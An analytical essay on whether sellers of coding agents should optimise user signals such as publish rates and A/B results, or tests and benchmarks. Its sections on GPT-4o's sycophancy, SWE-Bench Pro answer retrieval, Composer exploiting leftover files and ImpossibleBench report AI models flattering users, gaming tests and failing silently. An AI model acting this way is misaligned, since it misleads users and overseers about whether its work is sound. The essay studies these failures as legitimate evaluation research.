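An A/B test also has to record outcomes equally well in both groups. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Microsoft test in which extra code ran whenever someone clicked on a search result. The code slowed people down slightly, yet clicks seemed to rise. Browsers such as Safari often drop the message that reports a click if the user leaves the page before it is sent, and the delay gave more of those messages time to arrive. A keep rate could mislead in the same way. If a seller counts only lines that programmers leave exactly as written, an agent that adopts the programmer's usual formatting will score higher without writing better code.

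### A bug that raised revenue

Two of Microsoft's main measures of progress for its search engine, Bing, were its share of all searches and its revenue. When a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor search results, queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. A team guided by those increases would have released the bug to everyone.

To explain the result, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

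queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a stretch of activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so a change to the search engine can affect total queries only through queries per session and sessions per user. People who get poor results reword their query and try again, which raises queries per session. Satisfied people come back more often, which raises sessions per user. Queries per user is the product of these two numbers, so it can rise because the search engine got better or because it got worse.

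If the bug reduced sessions per user by 2%, queries per session must have risen by about 12% to produce a 10% rise in queries per user (0.98 × 1.12 ≈ 1.10). Revenue per user, which is queries per user times revenue per query, rose by 30%, so revenue per query rose by about 18% (1.30/1.10 ≈ 1.18). People clicked on the ads more because they looked more relevant next to bad results, although the ads themselves had not improved.

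Kohavi and colleagues recommend trying to raise sessions per user. They would reduce queries per session only if people still complete their tasks, because a fall can also mean that people gave up. A later Bing experiment supports this advice. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Bing deliberately made its results less relevant for some users, they at first worked harder to reword their queries, then gradually came back less often.

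Sessions per user is hard to measure precisely. For most metrics, a longer experiment narrows the margin of error because it includes more people. But over a month, the variation in sessions per user grew faster than the average, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra people. Bing could narrow the margin only by putting more users into the experiment each day.

An app builder could split its credit sales the same way, into projects per customer and credits per project, which would help separate new projects from repeated repairs.

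### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after A/B tests had favoured the update. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

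*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how the company chose the update. Engineers made many candidates and gave some users the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

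The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their own judgement to set against good numbers. OpenAI launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

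The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

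OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The focus on short-term feedback can't be the whole explanation if HH also did better on daily return, which is a form of retention. A longer test might have shown people tiring of the flattery, but OpenAI released the update before anyone could run one.

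The A/B test may also have correctly measured what most users liked. The users who complained were the most vocal and may not have been typical. When OpenAI released a less flattering model, GPT-5, in August, some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. If most users do like flattery, a larger or longer test of what they like would produce the same result.

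An A/B test also compares a new version only with the old one. OpenAI went back to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. If a test had found the next update no worse than that version, the update could still have been too sycophantic.

A seller that tests each change separately can also miss the combined effect of releasing them all. If it randomly and independently assigns each of two changes to half its users, a quarter of all users get both, and the seller can check that group before release. But detecting an interaction between the changes takes about four times as many users as detecting an effect of the same size from one change.

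After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a model's personality, even if the only evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Later in 2025, it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness.

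An app builder could adopt the same rules, but its reviewers would have to look harder for problems, because weak access rules don't show in a preview. Users could object to flattery within a day because it is obvious to anyone who reads the answer.

### Common gains and rare harms

How small an effect a test can detect depends on the number of users and on how common the outcome is. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula for the number needed in each is n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ², where σ² is the variance of the outcome and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). Rounding 2 × 2.8² up to 16 gives

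n = 16·p(1 − p)/δ²

Suppose 20% of Lovable's projects go online, and a new version of the agent raises that to 20.4%, a relative increase of 2%. To detect this, the test needs n = 16 × 0.2 × 0.8/0.004² = 160,000 projects in each group. Verbeek reports that users create around 200,000 projects a day on Lovable, so the company would have enough for both groups in under two days. The table compares this with a test for data leaks, assuming 0.5% of projects leak data with the old version.

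| Outcome | Old version | New version | Projects needed per group | Days of new projects for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 20% | 20.4% | 160,000 | 1.6 |
| Leaked data, every leak recorded | 0.5% | 0.55% | 318,000 | 3.2 |
| Leaked data, one leak in ten recorded | 0.05% | 0.055% | 3.2 million | 32 |
| Leaked data, every leak recorded | 0.5% | 0.51% | 8 million | 80 |

The first and last rows both show a 2% relative change, but the rarer outcome needs 50 times as many projects. Real tests would take longer than the table suggests. Users need time to publish, and Kohavi and colleagues treat a week as the minimum because behaviour differs between weekdays and weekends. Projects by the same user also resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number by different users.

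Lovable has enough projects to detect a rise in the leak rate from 0.5% to 0.55%, but it would lack a record of the leaks. A leak may come to light months after the test ends, when the company has replaced the agent many times, or nobody may ever report it. At 200,000 projects a day, the new version would produce 800 extra published projects and 100 extra leaks each day, and Lovable's dashboard would show only the extra published projects.

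A seller could count exposed databases instead of waiting for leaks. Suppose 10% of published apps let anyone read private data, roughly what a scan of showcased Lovable apps found in 2025. Detecting a rise to 11% takes 14,400 published apps per group. At a 20% publish rate, the two groups together need 144,000 new projects, less than a day's worth. The seller would have to test each app's access rules by trying to read the data.

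### Early trends and lucky winners

Results from the first few days often mislead. Kohavi and colleagues show a test in which both groups had the same version, yet the measured effect began well below zero and climbed steadily for four days, as it might if users were getting used to a new feature. Early averages vary widely because they include few users, and they settle as more arrive. If a change has no effect, the first day's estimate has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95% of estimates after three weeks.

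Some early effects are real but don't last. A novelty effect occurs when people try something because it is new. When Microsoft made the Hotmail link on its MSN home page open in a separate window, users clicked on it repeatedly at first, probably out of surprise. A primacy effect occurs when experienced users do worse until they learn the new design. Analysts can check for both by looking only at new users, who have no old habits, or by leaving out the first week.

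App builders have reason to expect novelty effects. If a new version produces more elaborate pages, existing customers may start projects just to see what it can do. At a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, summarised by Sigerson and colleagues, most participants considered novelty effects common but disagreed about how often they change a decision. In a Pinterest test, badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later.

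Some useless changes also win A/B tests by chance. Kohavi and colleagues write that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve, and they cite a report that about 10% of Google's experiments led to business changes. Suppose a seller tests 1,000 changes, of which 100 help. With an 80% chance of detecting each, it finds 80. Of the 900 useless changes, 2.5% will look like significant improvements by chance, adding about 22. So roughly 22% of the apparent successes are false, even though the seller used the usual 5% significance threshold.

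Small experiments are much less reliable. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) discusses a published test in which 12 of 75 visitors responded to a new web page, compared with 3 of 82 for the old one. The website that shared the test advertised a 337% improvement. The paper calculates a 63% chance that the result was a false positive, even if a third of such ideas work. Few sellers of coding agents have Lovable's traffic, and a small one could easily mistake a false positive for a real improvement.

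The more metrics a seller examines, the more false alarms it gets. With 20 independent metrics and no real effect on any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% threshold. A common correction divides that threshold by the number of metrics. This is sensible when a team is looking for improvements, but risky for guardrail metrics, where missing a real harm is a greater danger than a false alarm. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a given rise in exposed databases, correcting for 20 metrics cuts that chance to about 41%.

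### Predicting next year from this week

Most companies cannot wait a year for each result, so they use surrogates, which are early measurements that predict a later outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines two sets of data. An experiment shows how a change affects several early outcomes. Older records, from people who were not in the experiment, show how those early outcomes relate to the later one. In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies the effect on each early outcome by a weight estimated from the older records, then adds up the results.

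Athey and colleagues estimated the nine-year effects of a California job training programme using only the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records. Their estimates were close to the effects measured over the full nine years. Their estimate of the effect on employment was more precise than the direct measurement, with a standard error 35% smaller.

The method depends on three assumptions. Assignment in the experiment must be random, or as good as random after the analyst adjusts for what she already knows about people. The early outcomes must predict the later one equally well in both data sets. And the change must affect the later outcome only through the early ones, which statisticians call surrogacy. If no single data set includes the change, the early outcomes and the later outcome, the analyst cannot test surrogacy.

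Coding agents are likely to violate the last two assumptions. If a newer agent improves only the look of the preview, publishing predicts a working site less well than it did in the older records. If an agent writes weaker access rules, it harms the owner without affecting whether she publishes, so publishing, as the surrogate, doesn't reflect the harm.

Suppose older records show that publishing a project benefits its owner by $100 over the following year. A version of the agent that raises the publish rate from 20% to 20.4% then appears to add $0.40 per project. If the same version raises the share of projects that leak data from 0.5% to 0.55%, and a leak costs the owner $2,000, it takes away $1 per project. Owners end up $0.60 worse off on average, although the test was sound and publishing does benefit them. The two effects would cancel out if a leak cost $800.

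Medical statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug that regulators approved because it suppressed irregular heart rhythms, which were linked to a higher risk of death from heart disease. Later trials found that the drug increased cardiac deaths. The paradox can occur even when the surrogate correlates strongly with the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that it can also occur when the surrogate itself is known to have a beneficial effect.

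The statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging the danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out. All three give grounds for concern about the publish rate:

- Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Weak access rules would.
- Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Determined owners may be more likely both to publish and to make a success of the site.
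- Could the treatment affect the surrogate in different people from those whom the surrogate benefits? A more persuasive "your site is ready" message would mainly sway owners who were hesitating, and some of them had good reason to hesitate.

Industry experience is more encouraging than this theory. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results measured after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but the predictions missed at least a fifth of the versions that the 63-day results would have supported launching. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed that effects rarely change from good to bad over time, and that it is hard to do better than measuring the desired outcome early.

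But they also named exceptions, and two of them resemble an app builder's situation. Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content, as in the long-run recommender experiments, and when a game pushes players so hard to spend that they leave. Both involve an immediate gain and a harm that users discover later. Sellers of coding agents also change their products radically and often, and the workshop listed such changes as a case where early measurements predict poorly.

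The Netflix comparison was also limited to one company metric, measured at two dates. An early publish rate could predict a later publish rate almost perfectly but still be a poor predictor of whether customers' bookings arrive.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. But by the end of a year-long test of one version of a coding agent, the seller would have stopped using that version. The seller could instead compare two rules for choosing versions, which would stay the same as the versions changed. For a year, one random group of customers would get whichever version had the highest publish rate, and another would get whichever had the highest publish rate among those that also passed independent tests. At the end, the seller would check both groups' apps and ask their owners how well the apps had served them.

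### Better numbers from worse work

Even an immediate result can be hard to interpret when the product is an agent. ZenML reports that Replit sees this in its own A/B tests. An agent that costs less to run may have become more efficient, or may have silently stopped doing something useful. A drop in users' mood does not show which kinds of project went wrong or which users gave up. The table lists some examples of ambiguous results and measurements that could resolve them.

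| Result of the test | If the agent improved | If the agent got worse | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | It did more useful work | It repeated steps without progress | The finished app's test results |
| Lower cost | It needed fewer attempts | It skipped steps such as testing | A count of the steps it dropped |
| More annoyed replies | It reported faults that it used to hide | It made more mistakes | A sample of the replies, read by a person |
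| More publishing | More apps were ready | More apps looked ready | Independent tests of published apps |

These totals have the same problem as Bing's, since each combines something the user wants with something she doesn't. For example, the cost of a project is the number of attempts multiplied by the cost of each. Fewer attempts are good if the form works but bad if the user has given up on it, so the seller has to know whether it works.

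Averages also combine users who may respond differently to a change. According to ZenML's summary of an earlier talk, Replit learned that improving its agent for one audience can make it considerably worse for another. Suppose a change raises publishing by two percentage points among the 90% of users who don't code and lowers it by ten among the 10% who do. The average rises by 0.8 points, so the seller ships the change even though it made the agent worse for programmers. In medicine, *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work that estimates the share of people for whom a good early result could hide harm, an individual form of the surrogate paradox.

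### Advice withheld at random

Lovable's test of its stored advice is well designed, but the design doesn't settle which outcome to measure. When a user seems to be in trouble, the system normally gives the agent a relevant entry from the company's knowledge base. Verbeek explains that in a small random sample of these cases, it sends a blank instead. Lovable then compares projects that received the entry with projects that qualified for it but received the blank.

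Helpful advice could look harmful if it weren't randomly withheld from some troubled projects. Suppose 60% of trouble-free projects succeed, compared with 30% of troubled projects without advice and 33% with it. Only troubled projects get advice, so projects that received it would succeed much less often than projects that didn't. Randomly withholding advice allows a comparison between troubled projects with and without it, which shows the true benefit of 3 percentage points.

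The design is slow to produce results because each entry applies to few projects. If an entry matches 1,000 projects a day and Lovable withholds it from 5% of them, detecting a rise in success from 20% to 22% takes about 67 days. An even split would take 13 days but would deny the advice to half the users who need it. Verbeek says that entries go out of date as software packages change, so one that was right last quarter may now be wrong. Lovable may therefore have to judge some entries before it has enough data, and will sometimes discard a useful one or keep a useless one.

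A larger uncertainty is how Lovable defines success. It judges entries by "project success" and the stuck rate, but Verbeek's post and talk don't define project success. The measure probably includes whether users publish their projects.

Lovable's entries include advice on database authentication. Suppose customers of the repair shop can't save a booking because the access rules are too strict. With one entry, the agent lets each customer add her own bookings, and with another, it removes the rules altogether. Both solve the visible problem, so both would reduce the stuck rate and probably raise publishing, and the experiment would correctly show that each entry helps by those measures. Removing the rules might do better, since it works on the first attempt more often.

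Lovable could distinguish the two entries without changing the experiment's design. It already scans access rules before a project goes online, so it could compare the results for projects that got an entry with those that got a blank. If the scan only detects missing rules, not badly written ones, Lovable could also try to read another customer's booking in a sample of apps from each group.

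## Are tests and benchmarks a better target?

Lovable could find out which of its two entries had opened the table to everyone by trying to read another customer's booking, and the result would not depend on the publish rate. A seller might therefore drop conversion signals and use tests to choose or train its agent. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what the tests leave out and how easily an agent can pass them without doing the work.

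### How a test becomes a reward

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives more detail about the training tasks in which Composer rebuilds a deleted feature and tests determine its reward. An agent deletes the features, so Cursor can make these tasks in bulk. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. It also selected or created harder tasks during the run because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones.

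A model learns little from tasks that are too easy. Suppose it attempts a task eight times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. If six attempts pass and earn 1, and two fail and earn 0, the average is 0.75, so each pass counts as +0.25 and each failure as −0.75. If all eight pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Tests can also check things the owner of the bicycle repair shop would not. A test might confirm that her site stores a booking, as Replit's tester could, but it might also try to book the same slot twice or request the customer table as an unauthorized user. How the preview looks does not affect the result.

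In the earlier example, d is the influence of hidden quality on the score. People who write tests can make d as large as they like, but only for the faults they think of.

### Code that passes but isn't ready to use

Maintainers of open-source projects decide which proposed code changes, called pull requests, to merge. In August 2025 METR compared maintainers' tests with a fuller review. It gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without showing it the tests. The agent's work passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and found that none could be merged as it stood.

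Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar checks. One of them got the core functionality wrong. METR estimated that a passing pull request needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the original tasks.

A sample of four is very small. Even if half of all passing pull requests were good enough to merge, there would be a 6% chance of finding none among four. METR's own staff made these judgements, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

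METR (2026) followed up in March with a larger study. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

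On this scale, the automated tests still gave scores about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers did. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. Some had only stylistic problems, but others failed to fix the bug or broke other code. Weaker evidence suggested that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests.

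METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. When the maintainers reviewed code that their own projects had accepted, they rejected almost a third of it, so their approval is a noisy standard too.

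The shop owner's customers won't care about formatting or documentation. But she will probably ask for more changes, and those will be harder to make if the code is untidy and has no tests.

### Stricter grading for newer models

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since superseded several times. For more recent models, the best evidence on mergeable code comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task.

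FrontierCode tests whether the code works and also grades things that ordinary tests don't cover. It runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't detect the problem. It also checks that the agent hasn't changed unrelated files, and a language model reviews the style. A solution that breaks any rule the maintainer considers essential scores zero.

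One task asked for a single function that would print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program behaves correctly today, so a test of its behaviour would pass. But if a programmer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of that warning will go to the new destination.

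In June, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, added harder tasks and more essential rules. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, compared with 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, compared with 53.3%. These scores also reflect optional points of style, so the share of solutions that met every essential rule must be at least as high.

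Cognition's new version puts more weight on requirements that a careful programmer would infer. For example, if the request describes a bug that also exists in neighbouring code, the agent should fix it in both places. A test written from the request alone would miss the second bug.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar gap in METR's November 2026 update on AI capabilities. Models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, where work is checkable. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

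### Errors in the tests

Tests can also check the intended behaviour incorrectly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. OpenAI's researchers, working with AI agents, judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken, while a separate group of software engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. This figure could be too low, because neither group examined the tasks that the filter did not flag.

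Some tests rejected working code because it lacked a detail that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete work. Training on tests like these would teach a model to guess at unstated requirements and to stop before the work is done.

Even so, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken and a model fails only about 20% of all tasks, it must pass at least about a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. Others have tests that require a detail missing from the task description, which a model can supply only by guessing it or reproducing it from the original solution.

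OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and any hidden requirements in its tests.

### Passing without doing the work

Many benchmark tasks are old bugs whose fixes are public online. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor restricted access to the web and to each project's history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

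The 63% figure makes Opus 4.8 look less capable than it is. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of its original 87.1, but the restrictions lowered the score by only 14 points. If that drop came entirely from tasks where the model had retrieved the fix, it could solve about three-quarters of them without looking up the answer.

A programmer with a well-known bug may be happy for an agent to look up the fix. But when an agent looks up fixes on a benchmark, its score is a weaker guide to how it will do on a bug that nobody has fixed before, such as one in the shop owner's booking form.

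The same problem arises in training. Cursor found that Composer 2.5 sometimes recovered information about deleted or missing code from leftover files. A feature rebuilt this way could pass its tests, but the model would have learned to search for traces of the answer, which won't help a customer who wants something new. Cursor discovered this with automated monitoring, much as it had discovered that Composer was trying to avoid bad scores from users.

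*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models game tests by changing the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, so any solution that passed must have broken them. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected result was changed and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted one another. On short programming exercises with one changed result, it passed 2.9% of the time.

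Hiding the tests reduced these rates almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary tasks. Hidden tests may give less protection in training, because the model still receives a reward whenever its code passes and can gradually learn what kind of code passes. Automated monitors caught 86% to 89% of the gaming in the short exercises but only 42% to 65% in the larger projects.

The problem has persisted since OpenAI replaced GPT-5. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes one response, which is to give a score of zero to any attempt in which the model consults a source containing the solution.

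### Higher scores without more merges

If test scores measured usefulness well, developers should get more done with a higher-scoring model. In June 2026, a US export control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, which allowed a rare test of this. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had been using the model. Most of their work moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared the change in their results with the change among 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5.

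Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also found that developers who chose to upgrade to newer models merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than developers who didn't switch, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. So the higher-scoring models had no clear effect on either measure, though a modest benefit is possible.

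The merge rate had little room to rise, because the Fable 5 users were already merging almost 93% of their pull requests before the model came out. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the person who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical pull request took less than half an hour from opening to merging. These developers may have checked the code before opening the pull request, but their decision to merge is weak evidence of how good the code was.

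In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests, while the developers in Hua's study merged nearly everything. The studies covered different projects and models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a merge is much better evidence of quality when someone other than the agent's user has to approve it. A seller that used merges as a conversion signal would need to separate those merges from the ones users approved themselves.

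### Two explanations for silent failures

Twiss blamed user-acceptance training for code that runs but gives wrong results, such as the code in his experiment that used an invented column. Training on tests could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model is trained to repair a program that needs a missing column, and the test checks only that the program finishes. The model gets a reward of 1 if it invents the column, but 0 if it explains that the column is missing, because the program still fails. Twiss's results therefore fit both explanations equally well.

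ImpossibleBench gives the second explanation some support. Its tasks were similarly impossible, and the models often satisfied the tests when they should have reported the contradiction, even though there was no user to please. But the study tested finished models, so it could not show which part of their training was responsible. The instructions also had a large effect. When the researchers let the models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's rate of gaming the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%.

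The two explanations predict different behaviour elsewhere. Training on acceptance could teach a model to write reassuring messages or polish the preview, neither of which would help it pass an ordinary test. If a model is trained on tests, it could learn to write code that works only for the tested values, which wouldn't help it with a user who tries other values. Composer's behaviour can't show which explanation is right, because Cursor has trained it on both kinds of reward.

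### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could test this by training two groups of copies of one base model on the same tasks, in the same harness. They would reward one group when the person who requested the code accepted it, and the other when the code passed a set of tests. A copy without this training would show how often the base model already failed silently.

The researchers would then grade every copy on new tasks, with functional and security checks that were not used in training. A functional check might reload the booking site and look for the last booking, and a security check might try to read another customer's details. Some tasks should be impossible, like the one with the missing column. For these, the graders would record whether the model reported the problem or returned code that ran but was wrong.

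The acceptance reward should come from real people. Simulated users would accept bad code as often as their instructions led them to, so whoever wrote the instructions would determine the result. Half of the models trained on acceptance could learn from programmers' decisions and half from those of people who don't code. That would test Twiss's claim that the trouble began when inexperienced users arrived.

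Training both groups for the same number of steps would not make the comparison fair, because one reward might change the model faster. Gao and colleagues measured how far a model's output had moved from its starting point, and researchers could use that measure to compare the groups after both had moved the same distance. Otherwise, they might mistake the effect of stronger optimisation for the effect of a particular reward.

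Testing each model on about 300 impossible tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between silent failure rates of 20% and 30%. Training the same model twice can also give different results. If silent failure rates typically varied by five percentage points between training runs, the researchers would need about five runs with each reward.

Twiss's explanation would gain support if silent failures rose only in the models trained on acceptance. If they rose only in the models trained on tests, a seller who switched from user reactions to tests would make the problem worse. A rise in both groups would point to a shared cause, since neither reward gives credit for an honest report of failure. The researchers could check this by adding a group that was also rewarded for correctly reporting that a task was impossible.

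The security checks might show little difference between the groups, because most users don't check access rules and most ordinary tests don't cover them. In that case, neither reward would be enough for the shop owner's site.

Wen and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but both of their rewards were really tests, so their results don't show whether signals from real users are a worse target than the tests companies use. Cursor has the users, tasks and models to make this comparison, but no company appears to have published one.

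### Comparing the two targets

| | User behaviour | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Whether someone found the result useful enough to keep, publish or pay for | Whether the software does specific things, including in places the user never looks |
| What it misses | Faults that the user doesn't meet or recognise | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| How an agent games it | Hiding faults or avoiding difficult work | Finding the answer or fitting the code to the test |
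| Who notices | Users, if the fault is visible, or engineers who monitor sessions | Engineers who read the attempts or use fresh tests |

Sellers can reduce some of these weaknesses by using other measures alongside the tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor also rewarded Composer 2.5 for brief and elegant output. But each added measure is another proxy, and someone has to decide how much weight to give it.

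User behaviour can help developers decide which benchmark results matter more. In September, Lovable (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on its own benchmarks. At high effort, Fable 5.1 scored 17.2% higher on fixing and extending existing apps but 2.7% lower on building apps from scratch. The benchmarks can't show which result matters more, but Lovable knows that its customers spend more time changing existing apps than on any other kind of work, so the gain probably matters more to them. Lovable continued to run A/B tests and began sending stuck sessions to Fable 5.1.

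### Was the site worth building?

A test can check only what somebody thought to ask for. The shop owner asked for half-hour slots, and the tests might all confirm that customers can book them. But if most repairs take an hour, the site will cause trouble every day while passing every test. She will discover this by using the site, and when she asks to change the slots, the seller will learn of a problem that no test written from her original request could have found.

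The site's owner might also find that her customers prefer to phone, which would make the site useless to her even though it was correct and secure. She may then stop opening it or cancel her subscription. Satisfied owners sometimes leave too, but either action would be better evidence of the site's value than a perfect test score.

Her customers' behaviour would be more informative than her own. With her permission, the builder could count how many people complete a booking each month, if it hosts the site. Forty bookings would be good evidence that people want the site, which neither her click on "publish" nor a passing test can show.
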